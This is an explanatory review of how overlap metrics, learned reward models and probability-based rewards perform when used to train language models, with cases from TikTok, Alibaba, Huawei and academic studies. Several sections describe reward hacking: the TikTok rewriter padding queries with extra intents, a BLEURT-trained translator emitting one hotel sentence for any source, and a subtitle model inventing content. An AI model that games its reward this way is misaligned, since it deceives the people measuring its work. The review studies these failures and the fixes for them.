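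With these precautions, the critique reward helped. The final 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for a version trained without it. (The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the final model, but that does not match its seven scores.) The team also used each kind of reward model to train a chatbot. Averaged over four LLM judges, the chatbot trained with the critique-based model won 52% of comparisons against the other and lost 39%, and its responses were shorter.

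### Learned models that favour shared words

A reward model can favour particular words even if it was trained without any overlap score. Pang and colleagues trained a translation system on a reward that predicted, word by word, whether experts would mark an error. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as error-free, and eventually more than three-quarters of the system's translations contained one. Its BLEU score never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the system trained only on reference translations.

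Models that judge relevance to a search query often favour the query's own words. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, took passages that were irrelevant to a query and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

- a sentence that answered the question without using its words
- a sentence that mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of grouped words
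- the query itself

Four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then rated the passages from 0 to 3. The real answer usually got a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3, while passages with the bare query added often got a 3. Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages a 3 once they contained the query, but Qwen and Mistral were fairly robust.

Search models that compare numerical representations of texts can have a similar bias. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that these models gave higher scores to passages that repeated the main name in the query. Better models may depend less on shared words. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) found this pattern among nine models on one collection of Arabic poetry, but not on a second.

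### TikTok's query rewriter

The most detailed case of a policy exploiting such a bias comes from TikTok. *CoRe*, published in June 2026, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites a search query using the last video the user watched. Someone who searches for "python" just after watching a video about snakes probably wants more snake videos, so the rewritten query should say so explicitly.

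There is no correct rewrite to compare with, so the reward came from the relevance model that already ranked videos in the app. It scores how well a video matches a query, from 0 to 1. S_pos is a rewrite's average score on videos that users often clicked, S_neg is its average on videos that users were shown but ignored, and S_rand is its average on five random videos. The reward was

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{pos}}^{1.1}}{S_{\text{neg}}}\left(\frac{S_{\text{pos}}}{S_{\text{rand}}}\right)^{0.05}$$

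If S_pos rises by 10% and the other two stay the same, the reward rises by about 12%.

The team trained the rewriter with preference optimization, not GRPO. For each query, the policy wrote 30 rewrites, and training paired the two with the highest rewards with the two with the lowest. The main part of the loss, known as direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better rewrite q⁺ more likely relative to the worse one q⁻:

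$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(q^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(q^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q^-)}\right]\right)$$

The rewards only determine which rewrites form a pair. A pair needs a minimum gap in reward, but a larger gap has no further effect. A small bias in the relevance model can therefore have a large effect if it changes which rewrites reach the top two.

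The team retrained the rewriter every week. During a pilot, its rewrites slowly grew longer, and more and more of them were cut off at the 30-token limit. Separate monitors of average length and cutoff rate revealed the problem while the reward metrics were still improving.

The team inspected the rewrites and found that the policy had learned to add clauses naming several possible intents. For "python", such a rewrite might mention snakes, programming and Monty Python. The team concluded that the relevance model slightly favoured shared words. Clicked videos tended to cover more intents than ignored ones, so the extra keywords raised S_pos slightly and left S_neg almost unchanged. The relevance model received only the first 30 tokens, and the reward did not depend on whether the rewrite had been cut off, so excess length did not lower the reward.

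To fix this, the team multiplied the reward by two penalties, where L is the rewrite's length in tokens:

$$\min\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05} \times\ 0.98^{\,[\text{cut off}]}$$

The penalties are very small. A rewrite cut off at 30 tokens loses about 3% of its reward, so it still earns a higher reward if the extra keywords raise S_pos by more than 2.6%. There is no penalty for listing several intents within 25 tokens.

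The team tested the change by training two models on the same week of data, one with the penalties and one without, and evaluating both on the following week's data.

| Measure | Without penalties | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| S_pos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| S_pos / S_rand | 11.38 | 11.83 |
| Average length (tokens) | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off | 0.82 | 0.38 |

All three reward metrics rose, but the first is weak evidence of better rewrites because the paper defines it as the reward with the penalties included. If the team scored both models that way, the second model's lighter penalties would account for almost all of the 1.3% increase. The other two metrics include no penalties, so their increases are stronger evidence.

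The 5% rise in S_pos also raises a question about the team's explanation. If listing intents increased S_pos, a model with shorter rewrites should have scored lower. The penalties may have pushed the policy towards focused rewrites that the relevance model scored even higher, or listing intents may have raised S_pos less than the team thought. The team inferred the mechanism by inspection and did not test it, for example by adding and removing clauses while keeping the rest of a rewrite fixed. The results are better evidence that the penalties shortened the rewrites than that word overlap had made them grow.

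TikTok now deploys a new version only if all three reward metrics improve and four measures of the text, including length and the cut-off rate, stay within set limits. In the first five months under this rule, TikTok rejected 4 of 20 weekly versions, three because of the text measures.

### One kind of object, two research communities

TikTok's relevance model was already used to evaluate videos before it became a source of rewards. Gehrmann argues more generally that evaluation metrics and reward models are essentially the same kind of object. Both take a generated text and return a score that should agree with human judgment. But separate communities study them, use different terms and repeat each other's mistakes.

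Gehrmann measured the separation by collecting up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorting the works they cited by keywords such as "metric" and "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, but the pattern was stable from year to year.

Gehrmann's two experiments give more limited support. The first used a difficult test for reward models, in which the task was to pick the better of two translations. CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, beat GPT-4o by 86% to 80% on English to Chinese and by 68% to 61% on English to German. But it lost by 12 points on German to English and by 18 on Chinese to English, so its average was lower. In the second, a metric trained to judge whether summaries were faithful to their articles did better than any of the prompted language models.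 Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, compared with at most 0.50 for the language models, although it had the advantage of training on similar data.

The Alibaba case may better illustrate the harm caused by this separation. Scoring by recall rewarded excess critiques, a weakness that summarization contests had controlled with word limits. The later repetition resembles the problem that BLEU's clipping rule addressed in 2002. Researchers who thought of their reward as a metric might have anticipated both problems.

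But knowing the literature on metrics would not be enough, because a metric can be accurate on existing texts and still fail as a reward. Recall had the best result on Alibaba's 49 critiques. Gehrmann makes a related point with Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gehrmann also recommends that the two fields share methods without merging. Developers also need measures they do not train on. TikTok's length monitors worked because length was not part of the reward. Now that the reward penalizes length, a policy can learn to list several intents in a short rewrite, which those monitors would be less likely to detect.

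## Why has BLEU worked as a reward in some recent experiments?

Early experiments that trained models on BLEU and ROUGE raised the scores but did not reliably improve the text. In 2025, Chang and colleagues tried BLEU again with GRPO and ordinary chatbot requests, and found that it worked almost as well as a reward model. A study published a month later found that training on ROUGE-L made models worse, according to a GPT-4 judge. The two studies differ in so many other ways that the choice of metric may not explain the disagreement.

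### Agreement with chatbot users

Before training any models, Chang and colleagues tested whether BLEU scores could predict which answers people prefer. They took 889 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers and choose one. They scored both answers against references written by other language models and took the higher-scoring answer as the predicted preference.

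| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the last figure as 75.6%, which would put the larger reward model below the smaller one. BLEU is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With 889 requests, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so BLEU is close to the reward models whichever figure is correct.

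A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o already gave more than 72% agreement. Gemini's references gave less, probably because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with. Across reference models, agreement tended to be lower when the gap in length was larger (a correlation of −0.78).

Agreement was poor on mathematics and reasoning, where the same result can be written in many ways. This finding is about BLEU as a judge. The training prompts were mostly writing tasks, so the paper did not test BLEU as a reward for solving mathematics problems.

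### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues took a pool of 50,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 collection and trained on the 5,000 for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Each prompt in the pool had one reference answer. People wrote just under half of these references, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest.

The experiments started from base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been formally trained as assistants. Llama could barely handle chat requests, so it first received supervised training on the whole pool. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of chatbot requests, judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

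| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

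The Qwen models clearly learned something from BLEU, since random rewards did little for the larger one and harmed the smaller one. BLEU also performed nearly as well as the reward model. But the comparison with supervised training depends on how long that training lasts. One pass over 5,000 examples takes far fewer steps than GRPO, which samples eight responses to each prompt. With equal steps, supervised training on the same references beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the larger Qwen model and by 3.9 on the smaller, and matched it on Llama. The results show that training with BLEU can extract useful information from a reference, but not that it extracts more than supervised training does.

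BLEU did better on factual accuracy. VeriScore, an automatic tool, split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. Its F1 score depends on both the share of claims that the search supported and whether the answer made enough supported claims. The figures below are F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B, with the share of supported claims in brackets.

| Questions | Supervised | Reward model | BLEU |
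|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 (57.2%) | 60.7 (56.0%) | 60.5 (63.9%) |
| LongFact | 81.6 (82.6%) | 87.0 (81.6%) | 89.0 (84.9%) |
| AskHistorians | 51.4 (48.4%) | 50.5 (45.0%) | 54.2 (49.4%) |

The BLEU-trained model had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets, so it did not get its F1 scores just by writing more. This may be because names, dates and figures are hard to paraphrase, so a response has to get them right to match the reference. Nobody has tested this directly. The gains are modest. Asked about the world's oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka and gave her a wrong date of birth. The test did not include the untrained model.

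### The human comparison

Benchmarks judged by a model could miss reward hacking, so two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which model had written which answer. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

These percentages count ties in BLEU's favour. Together they cover 144 of 240 judgments, and the reward model's answer won outright in the other 96. Both annotators had a clear preference in only 63 of the 120 cases, so at least 57 judgments were ties and BLEU's answer won outright at most 87 times. That is close to parity, but no sign of an advantage for BLEU. The annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.34 where both had a preference), and nobody compared the BLEU-trained model with the untrained one.

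After training with BLEU, the model opened 27.1% of its answers with "Certainly!", and the 3-billion-parameter version did so 51.6% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the references used the word, so BLEU can't have been rewarding it. The models trained with the reward model similarly came to use "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified a tendency Qwen already had.

They did not report keyword strings or lists of candidate answers, possibly because the starting models rarely wrote them.

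### ROUGE-L makes tuned models worse

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, started from Qwen models that their developer had already tuned as assistants. They trained them with GRPO on 29,536 prompts, using one of four rewards:

- ROUGE-L
- BERTScore, which compares the two texts through a neural network's representations of their words
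- GRM-Llama-3B, a reward model that does not use the reference
- PrefBERT, their own small model, trained on 19,000 rated answers to predict how good a response is compared with its reference

GPT-4, which could see the reference, then graded the answers from 1 to 5. For the 3-billion-parameter models, four of the authors also graded answers without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of answers that received a 4 or 5.

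| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B | GPT-4, 3B | People, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.87% | 53.22% | 37.80% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.79% | 40.74% | 41.66% |
| BERTScore | 6.50% | 47.89% | 41.46% |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 65.73% | 71.55% | 31.7% |
| PrefBERT | 65.37% | 70.70% | 51.0% |
| Supervised, same references | 14.64% | 14.14% | 13.41% |

According to GPT-4's ratings, training on ROUGE-L made the smaller model much worse and also harmed the larger one. Human raters, who did not rate the 1.5-billion-parameter models, found that the larger one improved slightly. Their study of 150 prompts is too small to settle the disagreement. Five of its seven overall percentages match a whole number of answers out of 82, so the totals may cover only 82 answers per model, and the improvement would then amount to about three answers. The table of human ratings also contains an error, because PrefBERT's overall 51.0% is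 lower than its result on any of the three datasets.

The ROUGE-L model's average answer length fell from 194 words to 182, but the share of repeated word pairs rose from 4.69% to 8.59%, and the raters found the answers generic. Training with GRM-Llama-3B lengthened answers instead. Its policy was writing up to the length limit by step 60 and averaged 710 words per answer. GPT-4 rated these answers favorably, but people did not.

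The ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 during training, and Li and colleagues suggest that the signal may have been too weak. But under GRPO, even tiny differences in ROUGE-L produce full-sized updates. Those differences may have reflected wording more than quality, in which case the policy changed a lot without its answers getting better. The smaller model's collapse fits this explanation better than it fits a weak signal.

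### Later tests of BLEU

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the BLEU experiment at Huawei as a baseline for their own method. They used 10,000 randomly chosen prompts with references from GPT-4o mini, and averaged three runs. The scores below are averages over five instruction-following benchmarks and aren't comparable with the earlier averages, which used a different set of benchmarks.

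| Training | Qwen2.5-3B base | Qwen2.5-7B base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Supervised, same prompts | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Training with BLEU still gave a large gain over the base models, but it no longer nearly matched training with a reward model, trailing by 5 to 6 points. It made the tuned Llama model slightly worse overall, though not on every test. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 34.3 to 39.6, but its score on IFEval, which checks explicit instructions such as length limits, fell from 76.8 to 69.2. A response can share many n-grams with a reference and still break an instruction that the reference follows.

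BLEU's speed also made little difference to training time. Chang and colleagues found that it could score a response up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. But GRPO spends most of its time generating responses and learning from them, and in Huawei's runs a training step took 122 seconds with BLEU and 132 with a reward model. BLEU saves more by not needing preference data.

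*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) independently tested the released BLEU-trained models. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.7 on four chat and writing benchmarks, compared with about −5 for the base model. The paper reports an average of 30.2 for a version of the same base model trained with a reward model and taught to plan before answering, although the four scores it lists for that version average 35.3. The BLEU-trained model scored higher on one test, ArenaHard v2, by 12.8 to 10.8. The two trained models differed in their training prompts as well as their rewards, so this comparison is weaker than Huawei's.

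It also shows how much scores depend on the evaluation set-up. On WildBench, which runs from −100 to 100, the untrained base model scored −65.8 here but the equivalent of 3.6 in the original paper.

*Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, three versions of ROUGE and METEOR as rewards for answering questions about recordings. Each reward gave the best result on its own metric, usually with worse results on others, and BLEU gave the best average across metrics. Ranzato and colleagues had found much the same for headline generation ten years earlier. An average over such metrics is only weak evidence about which answers were best.

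### Matching keywords in order

The last row of Huawei's table is also partly an overlap reward. For each point that an answer should cover, GPT-4o mini picked out keywords from the references, about 15% of the words in all. The reward for a point compares the sequence of keywords in the reference, K_z, with the sequence in the response, K_y:

$$\frac{\text{LCS}(K_z, K_y)}{\max\big(|K_z|,\,|K_y|\big)}$$

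Small programs also checked features of style, such as length and headings, and the final reward was the average of the two parts.

Dividing by the longer sequence gives the smaller of precision and recall, as in Google's translation reward. When Jiang and colleagues replaced this score with the share of keywords present, a recall score, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8 and its answers became extremely wordy. They attribute this to both the loss of word order and the incentive to add keywords. The experiment changed both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

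### ROUGE-L for reasoning traces

Overlap can also supplement a reward for correct answers. In *LambdaPO*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with rewards for the right answer, the right format, and overlap between the model's reasoning and a reference solution, measured by ROUGE-L F1. They call the overlap reward a "semantic density reward", although it measures shared words.

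The BLEU reward is meant to rank the responses in a group when all of them are wrong and the correctness reward provides no training signal. However, a correct solution that uses a different method from the reference may score lower than one that follows it.

The new method beat ordinary GRPO by about 1 point on average with both Qwen3-4B (76.49 against 75.40) and Phi-4-mini. It also changed how advantages are calculated, so ROUGE-L accounts for at most part of this gain. In a separate test, the ROUGE-L part did help somewhat on AIME, a mathematics competition.

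ROUGE-L may also have affected length. If the reference solution has m words and the reasoning has n, F1 is at most 2m/(m + n). With a 300-word solution, the maximum is 0.14 for 4,000 words of reasoning and 0.07 for 8,000. In one published example, the new method solved a geometry problem in about 4,000 tokens, while GRPO used about 8,000 without finishing. Yuan and colleagues credit their advantage formula for the difference, but a reward that favours shorter reasoning could have contributed.

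### Why the results differ

The two 2025 studies differ in nearly every part of the set-up.

| | Chang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
| Starting models | Base, 3B to 8B | Tuned, 1.5B and 3B |
| References | People and language models | Reddit users, an older OpenAI model, web documents |
| Prompts | 5,000 hardest of 50,000 | 29,536, not chosen by difficulty |
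| Responses sampled in training | 40,000 | About 118,000 |
| Main judge | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4 |

The choice of metric is probably not the main reason BLEU worked. Chang and colleagues showed that neither BLEU's precision nor its brevity penalty agrees well with users on its own, but they did not train on the two parts separately. ROUGE-L agreed with users about as well as BLEU did. Training Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of BLEU and ROUGE-L, with five references per prompt, raised its score from 34.3 to 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone. BERTScore provides stronger evidence because both studies used it. Training with it also produced a score of 44.2 in the first study, but in the second it cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of good answers from 38.87% to 6.50%. Something other than the metric must explain this difference.

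The starting model is a more likely explanation. In Huawei's tests, BLEU raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model from 9.6 to 23.8, but the developer's tuned version already scored 29.3. If BLEU pulls both towards the same kind of answer, it will improve the base model and harm the tuned one. The small loss on the tuned Llama model fits this, as does Chang and colleagues' finding that supervised training before GRPO gave the Qwen models worse results than GRPO alone. But no one has published BLEU runs from the base and tuned versions of the same model with everything else equal. Tuned models can also improve with a reward that uses word matching, since the keyword and style reward raised the tuned Llama model from 40.9 to 46.3.

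References matter too, and here there is a direct test. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts and changed only the references:

| Source of references | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Original Tulu 3 references | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

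The strength of the model that wrote the references did not reliably predict how well they worked for training. References from a small Llama model worked better than those from DeepSeek-V3 and much better than those from Gemini. Length may explain Gemini's result, because its references averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write at most 512 during training, so the policy often could not match them.

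In the study by Li and colleagues, the references seem to have been worse than what the models could already write. Supervised training on them cut the 3-billion-parameter model's share of good answers from 53.22% to 14.14%. The average grade fell least, from 3.75 to 3.32 out of 5, on the prompts whose references came from a language model. If the references are worse than the model's own answers, a reward for resembling them will favour worse answers. Poor references are the most convincing explanation for the ROUGE-L result, but nobody has repeated the experiment with better ones. Good references are not enough, because supervised training on Huawei's references improved the tuned Llama model, while using BLEU as the reward made it slightly worse.

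Prompt selection had a large effect in the one study that tested it. Training with BLEU on the 1,000 hardest prompts gave a score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for 1,000 random prompts, 38.8 for medium ones and 33.4 for the easiest, which is slightly below the untrained model's score. Low-scoring prompts probably include many on which the base model went off topic or ignored the request, and BLEU can easily distinguish such answers from relevant ones. It is unknown whether difficult prompts would have helped the tuned models.

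There is less evidence on training length. Li and colleagues sampled about three times as many responses as the BLEU study, which gave their policies more opportunity to drift. In the BLEU study, training on 1,000 hard prompts gave a slightly better result than training on 5,000 (45.3 against 44.6), so longer training didn't help there. But neither comparison followed one policy over time with other conditions fixed, so we can only guess whether ROUGE-L would have looked better after a shorter run.

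The choice of judge accounts for some of the disagreement. GPT-4's scores and the human ratings differed on whether ROUGE-L had made the 3-billion-parameter model better or worse, and differed much more on GRM-Llama-3B. GPT-4 was also instructed to be as harsh as possible and to check answers against the reference. A different judge might therefore have reported a smaller loss at 3 billion parameters. It seems less likely that one would have reversed the fall from 38.87% to 8.79% at 1.5 billion, especially since GPT-4 gave the PrefBERT-trained model of that size 65.37%.

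## Do semantic similarity scores avoid the problem?

Semantic metrics compare texts using a neural network, so they can give credit to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. This removes one of the most common errors of BLEU and ROUGE, but it doesn't guarantee a good reward. Of the two 2025 studies that trained chatbots on BERTScore, one got better answers and the other got mostly worse ones.

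Some semantic similarity metrics compare a network's representations of the output and the reference, some predict the rating a person would give, and some measure how much probability the policy itself assigns to the reference answer.

### Comparing representations

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. For each reference token, BERTScore finds the most similar token in the answer, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Precision works the same way from the answer's side:

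$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(u_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i \cos(u_i, v_j)$$

The u's are the vectors of the m reference tokens, and the v's are those of the n answer tokens. Most users report the F1 of precision and recall. The result is token F1 with approximate matches, so "Elevation" can earn credit against "Relief". But a false answer that copies most of the reference can still score well. For example, every word of the answer "The drug is safe for children" has a close match in the reference "The drug is not safe for children".

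A simpler method turns each whole text into one vector, called an embedding, and computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. This tolerates changes in order and phrasing, but a wrong name or number in a long text may barely change the score.

### Predicting human ratings

BLEURT and COMET start from a pre-trained language model and learn to predict how people rate translations. BLEURT takes the translation and the reference as input, and COMET also takes the source text. Unlike BLEU, they can in principle learn that losing "not" matters more than losing "a".

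How much a trained metric learns depends on the ratings it is trained on and on its underlying model. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* cites a 2022 study that found COMET insensitive to numbers and names. BLEU does penalize a wrong number, though only slightly.

### The probability of the reference answer

A third approach needs no separate scoring model. The policy writes its reasoning z, and the training program then puts the reference answer y* in place of the policy's own answer and measures how probable the policy finds it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree:

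$$R_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\big]$$

The right-hand side is the average exact-match reward over all the answers the policy might give after the same reasoning, so VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling a single answer. Suppose the reference answer is "Mary Shelley". After sound reasoning about *Frankenstein*, the policy would write "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" 80% of the time and "Mary Shelley" 15% of the time. After unsound reasoning, it would write "Mary Shelley" 1% of the time. Exact match gives no reward to 85% of the soundly reasoned responses. VeriFree always gives the sound reasoning 0.15 and the unsound reasoning 0.01, so training can favor the sound reasoning.

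The policy also can't gain there by padding its answer or listing candidates, because the program discards it. But training still pushes the policy towards the reference's wording. Results improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms of each answer to a set of mathematics problems.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B's score from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a verifier model raised it to 65.9%. With smaller models, the two methods were within half a point of each other.

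Long answers are a problem for this reward. If a reference has 100 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only references of fewer than seven tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

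In the same example, this gives 0.9. They then subtract the score the reference gets without reasoning, so that an easily guessed answer doesn't inflate the reasoning's score.

To test the reward before training, people graded eight responses to each of 50 mathematical and 50 general questions. The test compared responses to the same question, as GRPO does. On the general questions, a rule-based checker ranked correct responses above wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, and a verifier model reached 0.69. The mean probability beat that verifier by at least 20%.

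The trained models also did well on seven reasoning benchmarks, where Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 with RLPR, 52.6 with rule-based rewards and 49.4 with VeriFree. Replacing the average with a product cut the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4 to 33.5. None of these benchmarks is scored with the training reward, so the gains are real improvements in accuracy, at least on questions with short answers.

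It is less clear that probability rewards help with long answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards on mathematics problems, mathematical proofs and ordinary instructions. Only the logarithm of the probability worked on all three. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the same quantity, because a reward of 0 or 1 gives too little detail. On proofs and instructions, however, the log-probability reward only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the models came to do almost no reasoning before answering. Length bonuses and KL penalties preserved the reasoning but made the results worse.

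The logarithm also changes how uncertainty affects the reward. Suppose the answer to a question is Paris 60% of the time and Rome 40%.

| Policy's belief after reasoning | Average probability reward | Average log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 99%, Rome 1% | 0.60 | −1.85 |
| Paris 60%, Rome 40% | 0.52 | −0.67 |

The plain probability favours overconfidence, as exact match does, while the logarithm favours an accurate degree of belief. But Zhou and colleagues point out a possible drawback. Training on the log-probability also raises the probability of the reference, and it gives this update the same weight whatever the reasoning was. If the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference is 6, the update still teaches the policy to answer 6. VeriFree gives such cases little weight because the reference is improbable after that reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that this difference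 in weighting explains any difference in results.

### Explanations for an entrance exam

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues made the most direct comparison of a semantic reward with ROUGE in *Shaping Explanations* (September 2025). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions from Italy's medical-school entrance exam and explain the answers. They first trained it on textbooks and tutors' explanations, then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO.

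The semantic reward compared embeddings of the model's explanation and the tutor's. Most explanations resemble one another, so the researchers subtracted the similarity to an average text from the dataset:

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 4\,\big[\cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{reference}}) - \cos(v_{\text{answer}}, v_{\text{average}})\big]$$

Other versions used ROUGE-L, both scores together, or an LLM judge. Every version also rewarded the correct answer, the right format and some visible reasoning.

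Three language models (gpt-oss 20b, GPT-5-nano and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of DeepSeek R1) then compared the explanations in pairs, without being told which version had written each one. The researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1466.8 |
| Textbooks and supervised fine-tuning only | 1484.7 |
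| GRPO, LLM judge | 1480.6 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507.1 |
| GRPO, semantic and ROUGE-L | 1542.3 |
| GRPO, semantic | 1554.4 |

ROUGE scored 40.3 points above the baseline, and the semantic reward scored 47.3 points above ROUGE, which means it won about 57% of comparisons with ROUGE. Adding ROUGE to the semantic reward lowered the score by 12.1 points, a win rate of about 48% against the semantic reward alone. That drop is small enough to be noise, and it may also come from the weighting, since Pappone and colleagues simply added the rewards together.

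The baseline also makes ROUGE look more effective than it was, because some of the 40.3-point gain probably came from earlier stages of training. A model trained only on a single pass through the textbooks scored 1503.8, almost as much as the model trained with ROUGE.

The LLM-judge reward did worst of the four, and Pappone and colleagues report that its results varied more between runs. The paper also describes the error bars that show this variation as the range across the three judges, so some of it may be disagreement between the judges about the explanations. Accuracy on the exam questions was about 58% with all three single rewards. The semantic reward therefore seems to have improved the model's explanations but not its accuracy, though no people rated the explanations.

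### A translation that fits any source

Semantic rewards can also fail in ways that BLEU does not. In 2023, *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* tested this with minimum risk training, the method that Shen and colleagues had used with BLEU. Each translation system learned first from reference translations and then trained to raise its score on one metric. The table shows how three scores had changed for English to German when the training metric peaked. BARTScore, in the last row, rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it.

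| Training metric | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. The system trained on BLEURT had learned to write a clumsy German sentence praising a hotel's location and staff, regardless of the source text. It produced this sentence 689 times and a copy with one different capital letter 386 times. Together, these made up more than a third of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the sentence 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

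The training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy for the system to produce. BLEURT was trained partly on artificial examples made from similar data, and the researchers suspect that this is why it did not penalize the sentences. The failure also depended on the language, since training on BLEURT caused no such collapse in translation into English.

A German-to-English system trained with BARTScore repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. A version of BARTScore that measured only how probable the reference was, given the translation, had a flaw closer to padding, because the system could add a certain ending to a correct translation without lowering the score.

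BLEU would give the hotel sentence a score near zero, because the sentence shares hardly any word sequences with the references. Mixing the BLEURT reward with the ordinary supervised loss prevented the collapse, as did averaging BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET. BERTScore looks safe in the table, though this may be because the experiment didn't push it hard enough to expose a flaw. It rose by only 0.7% and peaked after 100 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT.

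### Invented subtitles

Learned rewards had the same weakness two years later, with much larger models. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on subtitles for the Chinese video site Bilibili. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to rank GPT-4o's English translations above those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it did so 99.5% of the time.

The Qwen model then trained on this reward with GRPO. The reward kept rising and the translations were of normal length, but the model had begun adding content that was not in the source. GPT-4o, as the judge, rated the accuracy of its translations at 2.69, compared with 2.97 for supervised fine-tuning on the same source texts. The 99.5% measured how well the reward model could tell two translators apart, which was an easy task, and the reward model had not been trained on the kind of translation that the policy learned to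 write.

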